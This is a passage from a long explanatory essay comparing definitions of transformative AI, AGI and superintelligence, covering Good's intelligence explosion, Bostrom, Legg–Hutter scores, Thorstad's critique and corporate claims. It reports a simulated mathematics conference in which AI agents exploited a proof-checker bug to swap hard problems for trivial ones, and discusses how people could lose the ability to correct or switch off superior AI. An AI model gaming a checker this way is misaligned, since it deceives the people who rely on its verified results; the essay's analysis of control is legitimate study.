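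Speed is another source of disagreement. Forbes (2026) reports a statement organised by economists, including the same three, warning that AI could drive a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time. Neither of Karnofsky's definitions has a time limit, so a transition that took a century would also count.

Four hypothetical systems show how far the definitions diverge.

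| System | Karnofsky, short definition | Karnofsky, longer definition | 2019 survey definition | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms that permanently change warfare and little else | No | No | No | Narrowly transformative |
| AI that assists workers in every industry, with effects as large as electricity's | No | No | No | Transformative |
| AI that helps physicists develop cheap fusion power, which transforms the economy | Yes | No, if it could not have done the research unaided | No | Radically transformative |
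| Unreleased AI that could do the work earning 60% of world wages, at human cost | No | Yes | No | Probably radically transformative |

### Judging a system before its effects arrive

The short definition is hard to apply in time to be useful. *Transformative AI is a process*, a post on LessWrong, notes that people can determine exactly when a transformation started and finished only in hindsight. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most had yet to happen. Someone inspecting a steam engine that year could not have known this. Even hindsight may not settle the matter. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that scholars still disagree about how much the steam engine contributed on its own, and that past transformations seem to have come from clusters of technologies.

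This matters less to a grant-maker than to a regulator. A grant-maker can act on a modest probability that AI will be transformative. A regulator whose rules apply only to transformative AI has to decide whether a particular system is covered before its effects are obvious.

The unreleased AI in the last row of the table counts as transformative only if being capable of causing a transition is enough. If an AI must actually cause one, this system could start to qualify after its owner put it on sale, without any change to the system. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI X-risk* favours transformative AI as a milestone, but acknowledges great uncertainty about how much time will pass between the AI's creation, its deployment and the transformation of society. A threshold based on the transformation of society could leave little time to prepare.

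Karnofsky's longer definition answers much of this, because it is largely about what AI systems can do. An evaluator could check the second condition before release by giving a system the relevant tasks and comparing its work and costs with those of human workers. Later definitions also tend to refer to potential. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do so explicitly, because nobody can be certain of a system's effects in advance. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, writes of AI "powerful enough" to bring about a qualitatively different future. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy concerned a model that would have an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution's if people ran many copies of it. The unreleased AI can count as transformative under all these definitions.

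The answer works best for the second condition, however. Under the first, an evaluator might establish that an AI can do everything a physicist does and still not know whether its reactor will transform the economy. The third condition also depends on what a technology later brings about. The second condition is also the closest to AGI, since a machine that can do the work earning half the world's wages must be fairly broad, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI in similar terms. Narrow systems can meet the other two conditions, which gives transformative AI its main advantage over AGI as a threshold. But to apply those conditions early, an evaluator has to predict what people will do with a system's discoveries.

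## The case for superintelligence as the threshold

Those who treat superintelligence as the threshold that matters think people might no longer decide what to do with AI's discoveries once AI is more capable than humanity as a whole. Until then, people can check a system's work, compete with it, or correct it by retraining it or switching it off. All of these depend on people being better than the machine at something important. An auditor can catch a machine's false accounts by knowing more about fraud, and engineers can shut down a faulty system that cannot foresee what they will do. Stockfish beats everyone at chess, but its opponent can still switch it off. A superintelligence would be better than people at auditing, engineering, strategy and persuasion, so people would have no obvious advantage left.

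The worry about machines smarter than people predates the term "superintelligence". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. Turing thought that humanity would feel greatly humbled even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. People who regard superintelligence as the decisive threshold doubt that the off switch would keep working. Whether a machine would try to resist is a separate question, covered in the arguments about AI takeover.

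People may keep the ability to check answers longer than any other, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify a proof line by line. Someone who could never have found such a proof can still trust it. But no program can verify an economic policy or a peace treaty in this way, and proof checkers have bugs. Genewein and colleagues also describe a study in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats.

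### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect machines to pass the human level quickly. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He expected that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to utopia or to human extinction, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

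The better-known version came six years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good opened the paper with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it, a condition quoted in full in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*

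Chalmers (2010) fills in a missing step by arguing that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself.

Good's definition has a weakness at this step because it compares the machine with individual people. Large teams design advanced machines, so a machine that surpassed every individual might still be a worse designer than the laboratory that built it, as a brilliant engineer working alone would be. To start the chain, the machine, or many copies of it, has to design better than the whole team.

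Good's argument also leaves open how large each improvement is, so it shows that improvement could continue but not that it would explode. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the next improvement is 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. If each improvement stays at 10 per cent, the 73rd successor is more than a thousand times better than the first machine.

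### Bostrom's three forms

Most writers now follow Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in requiring performance that greatly exceeds the human level in virtually all domains. "Greatly" excludes a system that is only slightly better than the best experts, while "virtually all" allows a few gaps. The definition does not require a machine, and Bostrom also considered genetic enhancement and better-organised groups of people. He distinguished three forms:

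- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Brain cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles. A mind working 10,000 times faster than a person's would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group across many general fields.
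- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee sped up 10,000 times would still not learn algebra.

People would lose control of each form in a different way. A fast mind could carry out a long plan before people had time to respond. A huge collective could produce more work than people could read, even if they could understand all of it. A mind of higher quality could reason in ways that people couldn't follow, however much time they had. Bostrom argued that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so the order in which they arrive might affect the warning signs more than the outcome.

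### How far above people?

I. J. Good compared a machine with the cleverest individual. But people usually check, compete with and correct powerful systems through organisations such as regulators, rival firms and armies, so the machine should be compared with large groups. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., June 2026) sets such a test, comparing a system with ten years' work by tens of thousands of experts using the technology of 2010.

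A superintelligence has to outperform a large group of human experts in a tenth of the time or less. If the group has 20,000 members and works for ten years, the machine must do better than 200,000 person-years of expert work in a year at most. A group that size is comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation. This bar is well above the top level of the Google DeepMind grid, which compares a system only with individuals. It also avoids disputes over what counts as one system, since a superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks without surpassing them would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

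Genewein and colleagues also consider a test they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is a superintelligence if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with help from a large group of people. Chess illustrates the test for a single task. For some years after a computer beat the world champion, a strong engine with human help could beat an engine playing alone, but today people add very little.

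They give two reasons for not adopting this test. It could be much harder to meet, because people with powerful AI tools might still improve the work of a system that had long since outperformed any group from 2010. The name could also mislead, because even if people could add nothing to the thinking, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results they find useful and worthwhile, and so would be far from obsolete.

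The rejected test, human obsolescence, is arguably closer to the reason for caring about superintelligence, because people trying to restrain such a system would have the technology of their own time, including other AI systems, rather than that of 2010. A machine could pass the 2010 test while people with good AI tools could still spot its errors. But human obsolescence measures only whether people improve a system's performance, and people who couldn't improve its plans might still have good reason to veto one.

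Both tests would be hard to run. Genewein and colleagues doubt that people would recognise a superintelligence if they were given one, particularly if they used it only for mundane tasks. Directly comparing a system with tens of thousands of experts working on a project for ten years would be impractical.

### A single scale for AGI and superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues keep their definitions informal but base them on a mathematical measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. The Legg–Hutter score measures how well an agent does, on average, across every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

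Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses an action from everything that has happened so far.
- **E** is the set of all computable environments. Each environment, **μ**, determines what the agent observes and what reward it receives. For example, μ might be a game of noughts and crosses with a reward for winning.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
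- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight given to the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so simple environments count for more.
- **Υ(π)**, the sum of all the weighted rewards, is the agent's intelligence.

If there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 4 bits, their weights in the sum would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

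| Agent | Reward in 2-bit environment | Reward in 3-bit environment | Reward in 4-bit environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Superintelligence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The generalist and the superintelligence differ only in how much reward they obtain, so they are two points on one scale. Genewein and colleagues therefore do not think either term needs an exact boundary. A large gap between the two scores is enough for them to ask how a system might get from one to the other.

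One perfect result puts the specialist above the generalist despite two complete failures, which is the drawback of averages that Fourati objected to. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that two agents with similar scores may have very different abilities. The weights also have little to do with what people care about. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, chess would have a weight of about 1 in 10^301. Evaluators could restrict the sum to tasks people care about, but many theorems about the measure would then no longer hold.

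Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The theory does identify the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, considers simple ones more likely, updates its beliefs as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is also impossible to compute, so real machines can only approximate it.

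The human level has no special place on this scale. This supports the view that AI need not stop there, but it also means that the formula cannot show where people would lose control, which depends on how well people perform, what tools they have and how they organise themselves. A system far above the human level would still have limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games to search, and that it would still have to wait for chemical reactions and construction work. But it would only have to be much better than people for them to lose control.

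### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, especially if AIs work in groups. Developers can run software on faster computers, pause it, move it and copy it along with everything it has learned, none of which they can do with a human expert. Their report describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time.

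**Scaling** means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends increase "effective compute" about elevenfold a year, which the researchers round down to tenfold, or a factor of ten billion over a decade. They expect the cost of a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year even if spending stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

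The trend may not last. Chips, electricity and investment may not grow fast enough, and moving data between thousands of chips takes longer as models grow. High-quality text could also run out this decade. Models can produce their own training data, but their performance may level off or get worse if developers simply train them on their own output. One remedy is to train models in simulated environments. Another is to give a model extra computing time to improve its answers and then train the next model on the results, much as AlphaZero improved by playing against itself.

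**New paradigms** would replace the current approach, in which developers train a large neural network to predict text and then refine it for particular uses. A new method might learn from far less data or use far less energy. This route is the hardest to forecast. The advantages of a promising idea may appear only at a scale that is expensive to reach, and breakthroughs may become harder to find as the field matures.

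A new paradigm may be necessary if today's systems face what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as is used now, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reach general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation. If they are right, systems that learn from human writing may be very good at recombining human concepts but bad at inventing new ones. Recent AI proofs do not settle the question, because proving a theorem usually means working with concepts that mathematicians have already defined. A system that did form new scientific concepts would still have to test them in experiments, which take time.

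**Collectives** of AGIs could outperform their members, as a research institute outperforms any one scientist. An AI chief executive could talk to every worker directly, so an AI company might need fewer layers of management than a human one. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than now, would amount to superintelligence. But more copies need more computing power, and larger groups spend more effort on coordination. Copies of one model may also lack the variety of skills that makes human teams effective, and falsehoods can spread quickly among them. Some problems are also hard to divide, such as a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last.

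**Recursive improvement**, the route Good described, uses AI to improve AI. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms and compare them to human evolution. AI systems can write better code and design better chips, which resembles genetic change. They can produce proofs, software and worked solutions for later systems to learn from, which resembles culture. They can also divide up work and use the time saved to specialise further, as human societies did. Weak forms of recursive improvement are arguably under way, since AI already speeds up coding for AI research.

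Even fully automated AI research would have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to build chips. It would also need a reliable way to tell whether each new system was better than the last. That becomes difficult above human level, where people can no longer supply the right answers. A system under strong pressure to raise its score may also exploit mistakes in the test, as the agents at the simulated conference did. Genewein and colleagues regard this as one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive improvement.

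Governments could deliberately slow progress on all four routes, though economic and military competition would push the other way.

### Would growth explode?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But he denies there is good evidence that recursive self-improvement would then quickly make it orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

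One of his targets is a model from Bostrom's book:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. If the system does the work itself, optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change of I is also proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I ÷ (1/I), or I². Growth is then hyperbolic, meaning that intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. According to Thorstad, intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

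Bostrom supported the assumption that recalcitrance falls with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If constant effort keeps doubling a system's capacity, each unit of improvement must be getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry had to spend far more to keep up. The number of transistors is also a poor measure of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

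Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because whether a gain is linear depends on the units used to measure it. A 400-point lead in chess rating means odds of about ten to one, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

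His other objections apply to research in general. Good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can hold back a process. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous and leaves the last tenth unchanged, the job gets only ten times faster. Finally, rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

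Thorstad's critics accept that ideas get harder to find but deny that this rules out an explosion. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, contrasts economic evidence that research productivity is falling sharply with a reply by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still accelerate if the returns to research diminish slowly enough. Suppose better software lets the same chips run four times as many AI researchers. Progress would be twice as fast if each researcher became half as productive, but half as fast if each became an eighth as productive. Progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than research productivity falls.

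Thorstad's example can support either side. Productivity in semiconductor research fell eighteenfold while the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold, so a workforce that had grown in step with transistors would easily have made up for the loss. Human researchers take years to train, but at the rates Genewein and colleagues assume, a developer could run eighteen times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year. But extra researchers are of limited use if they all have to wait for the same experiments.

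In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) separate a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one. They consider the weak version nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend, but they also argue from data on machine learning that even strong growth is plausible. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper online, one reader objected that running a second copy of an AI is not like hiring a second researcher, because the copy brings no new ideas or training. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imaginary engineer, Ava. Copies of Ava could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to hire weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots.

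Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts even if growth accelerates. Each round of improvement takes time, and growth can approach infinity only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, faster-than-exponential growth would probably end.

These limits matter less for superintelligence than for unlimited growth in intelligence. A system could pass the 2010 test without godlike powers, either after several years of fast but not explosive growth or because its owner ran a very large number of AGIs. Thorstad's case is therefore much stronger against an explosion within days or months than against superintelligence itself. Speed still affects how useful the threshold is. Slow growth would give people time to study such systems and build rivals to them, while an explosion could take AI past the threshold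 before anyone had finished checking whether AI had reached it.

### How companies use the word

Companies often use "superintelligence" more loosely. Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and *Pathways to AGI* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI increasingly describes the goal as superintelligence instead of AGI. Mustafa Suleyman announced Microsoft's version, "humanist superintelligence", in 2025. Microsoft defines AGI as AI that matches people at all tasks and superintelligence as a stage far beyond it, but adds that the technology must work "in service of people".

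*Pathways to AGI* takes a sceptical view of this shift in goals. It argues that if superintelligence always seems near but never arrives, a company can market each small improvement as a step towards it and put off questions about audits, legal liability and compensation for harm.

Microsoft's phrase differs from the strict sense by including a promise about whom the system will serve. Bostrom's definition concerns only ability, so it would also apply to a system that worked against people. Microsoft's phrase can also cover much narrower systems. In his announcement, Suleyman favoured AI that stays within set limits and tends to specialise in one domain, and his examples included "medical superintelligence". A system that diagnosed illness better than any doctor and did little else would be narrow superhuman AI, like AlphaFold. Doctors could compare its diagnoses with what later happened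 to their patients, and hospitals could stop using it.

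## The case against any single threshold

Some researchers want the field to build specialized systems, like Suleyman's medical system, instead of general ones. Their view that AGI is the wrong target is easy to confuse with two complaints about the term, that it hides choices about values and that nobody agrees on what it refers to. An agreed definition would resolve the last complaint, but AGI could still be the wrong target, and the term could still hide political choices about values.

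### Is human breadth the wrong target?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are not general at all. They argue that evolution made people good at what kept their ancestors alive, and that people mistake this range for generality because they can't see what lies outside it. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player ever, but he is good only by human standards, because programmers can now write a program that plays much better without great difficulty.

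Gopnik's objection to general intelligence was similar. Goldfeder and colleagues add an argument against trying to build it, based on the 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method works best on every problem. Suppose a program has to guess the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. Always guessing a repeat of the last digit works perfectly on 1111 and fails on 1010, while always guessing a change does the reverse. Averaged over all possible strings, every method is right half the time. A method can do better only by making assumptions that suit some problems and not others.

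A developer with a fixed budget also has less to spend on each task as the number of tasks grows. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, whose makers concentrated on one scientific problem, and doubt that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a specialized system at either task.

The theorem proves less than this, because it weights every possible problem equally, and most of those are random noise that nobody wants to solve. Office jobs share language, arithmetic and facts about the world, so learning one can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but warn that unrelated ones can interfere. They also count it as specialisation when some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network, but the customer still gets one system that does many jobs.

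Demis Hassabis objected in December 2025 that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This answers Hassabis's claim about brains well, but the case for AGI depends only on the problems that employers pay people to solve.

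Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) is a proposed replacement for AGI. An SAI could learn to beat people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The proposed measure is how fast it learns new skills, because a checklist of skills would never end. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes a milder proposal. It treats adaptation as a missing stage between narrow and general AI, and calls the direct pursuit of AGI premature.

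The definition of SAI repeats much of what Goldfeder and colleagues reject. It covers "any task people can do", which is the human range again, and the standard is now superhuman. Learning speed is also not enough as a measure, because a system that learns ten tasks in an hour each, and can learn nothing else, is faster than one that needs a day per task but can learn a thousand. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's charter because testing its definition would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but so would testing for SAI. They also leave open what makes a task useful, suggesting economic value or social agreement as candidates, although the answer decides which tasks count.

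ARC-AGI-3, the set of unexplained games described earlier, comes close to measuring adaptation. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. Yet ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers only "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency". A threshold based on adaptation would therefore raise the same disputes about which test to use and how to run it.

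The argument from specialisation is even stronger against superintelligence, which requires far higher performance across the same breadth. It barely applies to transformative AI, because a specialised system can meet Karnofsky's definition.

### Does the word do harm?

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines AGI must therefore decide which abilities are worth having. The paper argues that this is a political and ethical decision, and that researchers often present it as a technical one.

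Morris and colleagues don't explain why their grid leaves out physical tasks, which are no harder to test. One well-known test, for example, asks a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2023 two prominent AI researchers declared that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. The models were then bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so the researchers implied that these skills mattered less, but they did not say why.

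Many definitions also treat intelligence as skill at reaching any given goal, which leaves out the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. A laboratory using such a definition would have little reason to build a machine that could question its instructions. People disagree about whether they want such machines, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart think the people AI will affect should have a say, for instance through citizens' assemblies.

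A larger group took the argument further. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that making AGI the field's guiding goal worsens six existing problems:

- **Illusion of consensus:** researchers use the same word and overlook their disagreement about goals.
- **Supercharging bad science:** vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can properly test.
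- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers treat ethical and political choices as purely technical.
- **Goal lottery:** money, fashion or luck favours goals with little merit of their own, such as the top score on a popular benchmark.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed work grows.
- **Normalized exclusion:** affected communities and experts from other fields have little influence over what gets built.

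"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" recommends setting specific goals, pursuing many of them at once and involving more people in choosing them. Funders could, for example, divide computing power among several research programmes instead of using most of it for AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough. They concede that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps, and that others might too. But they think "intelligence" and "generality" carry so much cultural weight that people will keep projecting hopes and fears onto AGI, however carefully someone defines it. The computer scientist Ben Recht warns in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that talk of imminent AGI could obscure the effects AI is having now.

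The examples make a good case that definitions of AGI contain value judgements. Definitions of transformative AI and superintelligence do too, since somebody has to decide which changes are as important as the industrial revolution, or which domains a superintelligence may fail at. But a threshold can express a value judgement and still be useful. Setting a speed limit, for example, means weighing lives against travel time, but drivers can easily tell whether they are over the limit.

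The evidence that the word itself does harm is weaker. Benchmark-chasing and unequal access to computing power also occur in AI research unrelated to AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't. They suggest "the support and benefit of human beings" as a unifying goal if researchers insist on having one, but that goal is at least as open to dispute as AGI.

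### One claim, several verdicts

A speed limit works because everyone agrees on what a kilometre per hour is. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), J. E. Aguilera Briones examines whether any definition of AGI could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. The paper's framework, DAF-AGI, rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Clear test:** could competent evaluators run a test and agree on the result?
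- **Breadth:** does the definition require ability across different domains, fixed in advance, or on tasks the system was not prepared for?
- **Autonomy:** does it state whether the system must set its own goals?
- **Comparison group:** does it specify whom or what the system has to match?
- **Stability:** does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can challenge it and who may change the rule.

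Aguilera Briones then tested a typical claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison group | Stability | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
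| Economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| Position on a grid (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only Emerging |
| Profile of human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
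| Nothing, because values conflict (*Unsocial Intelligence*) | Low | – | – | – | – | No verdict possible |

The first and fourth rows both use a well-educated adult as the benchmark, but their verdicts differ. A system can qualify under the first by beating that adult on a favourable selection of tasks, while the fourth requires it to match the adult on all ten abilities, including storing memories, for which GPT-5 scored zero. More test results could not have resolved this disagreement, because the two sides would count different results.

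Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, scored them and constructed the claim, and says the exercise shows that the framework is plausible, not that it is valid. Nobody has checked whether other raters would give the same scores. Only the first row can support the claim, and its definition is a composite that Aguilera Briones assembled from common phrases, so no researcher or company has defended it in that form. The "no" under Chollet's definition also relied partly on outdated evidence, a best competition score of 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 from well before Astra's results on that benchmark's successor.

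Actual claims that AGI has arrived have been even less precise. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Brockman conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Mondaq's *Special Edition*. Huang had made the claim before, but by a much weaker standard, which R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

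The scope of a claim can also be unclear. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came out within days of these statements, but a more capable internal model found it, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. A commenter on *The term AGI is almost useless at this point (linkpost)* raises another ambiguity by asking when humans became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The usual answer is the 1960s, but one could also say the Stone Age, since people already had the brains and lacked only the right surroundings, or never, since no one person locked in a room with a notepad could do it. Evaluators make the same choice when they decide how much help a machine may have.

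In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI had a settled meaning for years, namely flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people who announce its arrival have recently weakened it to success on benchmarks. They are right that some of these claims have changed the standard, but the old consensus was looser than they suggest. Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industrial and military work, and OpenAI's charter has used an economic standard since 2018.

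### A vague word can still point somewhere

Many useful words have no sharp boundary. People use "bald" without trouble because most cases are clear, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to qualify. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, says that "AGI" used to work this way. She compares the term to a cloud of related ideas. When AI could only filter spam or read postcodes, the whole cloud was far away, so it didn't matter which part a speaker meant. Today's systems are inside the cloud, beyond some definitions of AGI and well short of others.

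The choice of definition matters more as AGI gets closer. Suppose AI meets a loose definition of AGI in 2026, a stricter one in 2030 and the strictest in 2040. For someone in 2000, these dates are 26 to 40 years away, and "in a few decades" covers them all. For someone in 2027, the first date has passed, the second is three years away and the third is thirteen, so whether they see AGI as past, urgent or distant depends on which definition they use.

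*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a January 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that people disagree about AGI because it is close. It compares them to friends travelling to New York from far away, who agree easily on the direction and start to argue about boroughs and theatres only as they get close. A commenter replied that people also disagree about the date of the Second Coming, which doesn't bring it any nearer. The disagreement may show that AI has met somebody's definition of AGI, but it is little evidence that AI is close to meeting a demanding one, such as being able to build structures around a star to capture its energy.

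OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft made money depend on a vague term, AGI, and the companies have since revised those terms twice. According to Aguilera Briones, the 2019 terms apparently let OpenAI decide when it had achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that a verified declaration would end some of Microsoft's exclusive rights. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. They did not explain the change, so the case is consistent with Toner's argument but doesn't confirm it.

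The objection that AGI has no settled meaning therefore matters only when someone has to decide whether a system qualifies. It was a poor reason to avoid the word in 2005, but it is a good reason not to let an undefined "AGI" trigger a payment or a law now. Pointing out that a term can be useful despite vague boundaries doesn't answer the argument that definitions contain value judgements, because people can agree on what counts as progress towards AGI and still disagree about whether to pursue it. It also doesn't help if human breadth is the wrong target. But SAI, the proposed replacement, needs a range of tasks too, so Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger case that human breadth is an arbitrary goal than that SAI is a better one.

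Toner thinks superintelligence is still far enough away to be useful as a direction. The LessWrong post that shared her essay disagrees, arguing that AI could soon be superhuman at any task where a computer can check the answers. But that would be narrow superhuman AI rather than superintelligence. Companies now use the word more loosely, which is a more serious threat to its usefulness.

People can still choose a definition, but one definition is unlikely to suit every purpose. Aguilera Briones rated definitions for settling public claims, and notes that a forecaster would prefer one tied to measurable trends, while someone who wants early protection against a danger should accept some false alarms. A smoke detector is still useful if burnt toast sometimes sets it off, but a court needs stronger evidence to convict someone.

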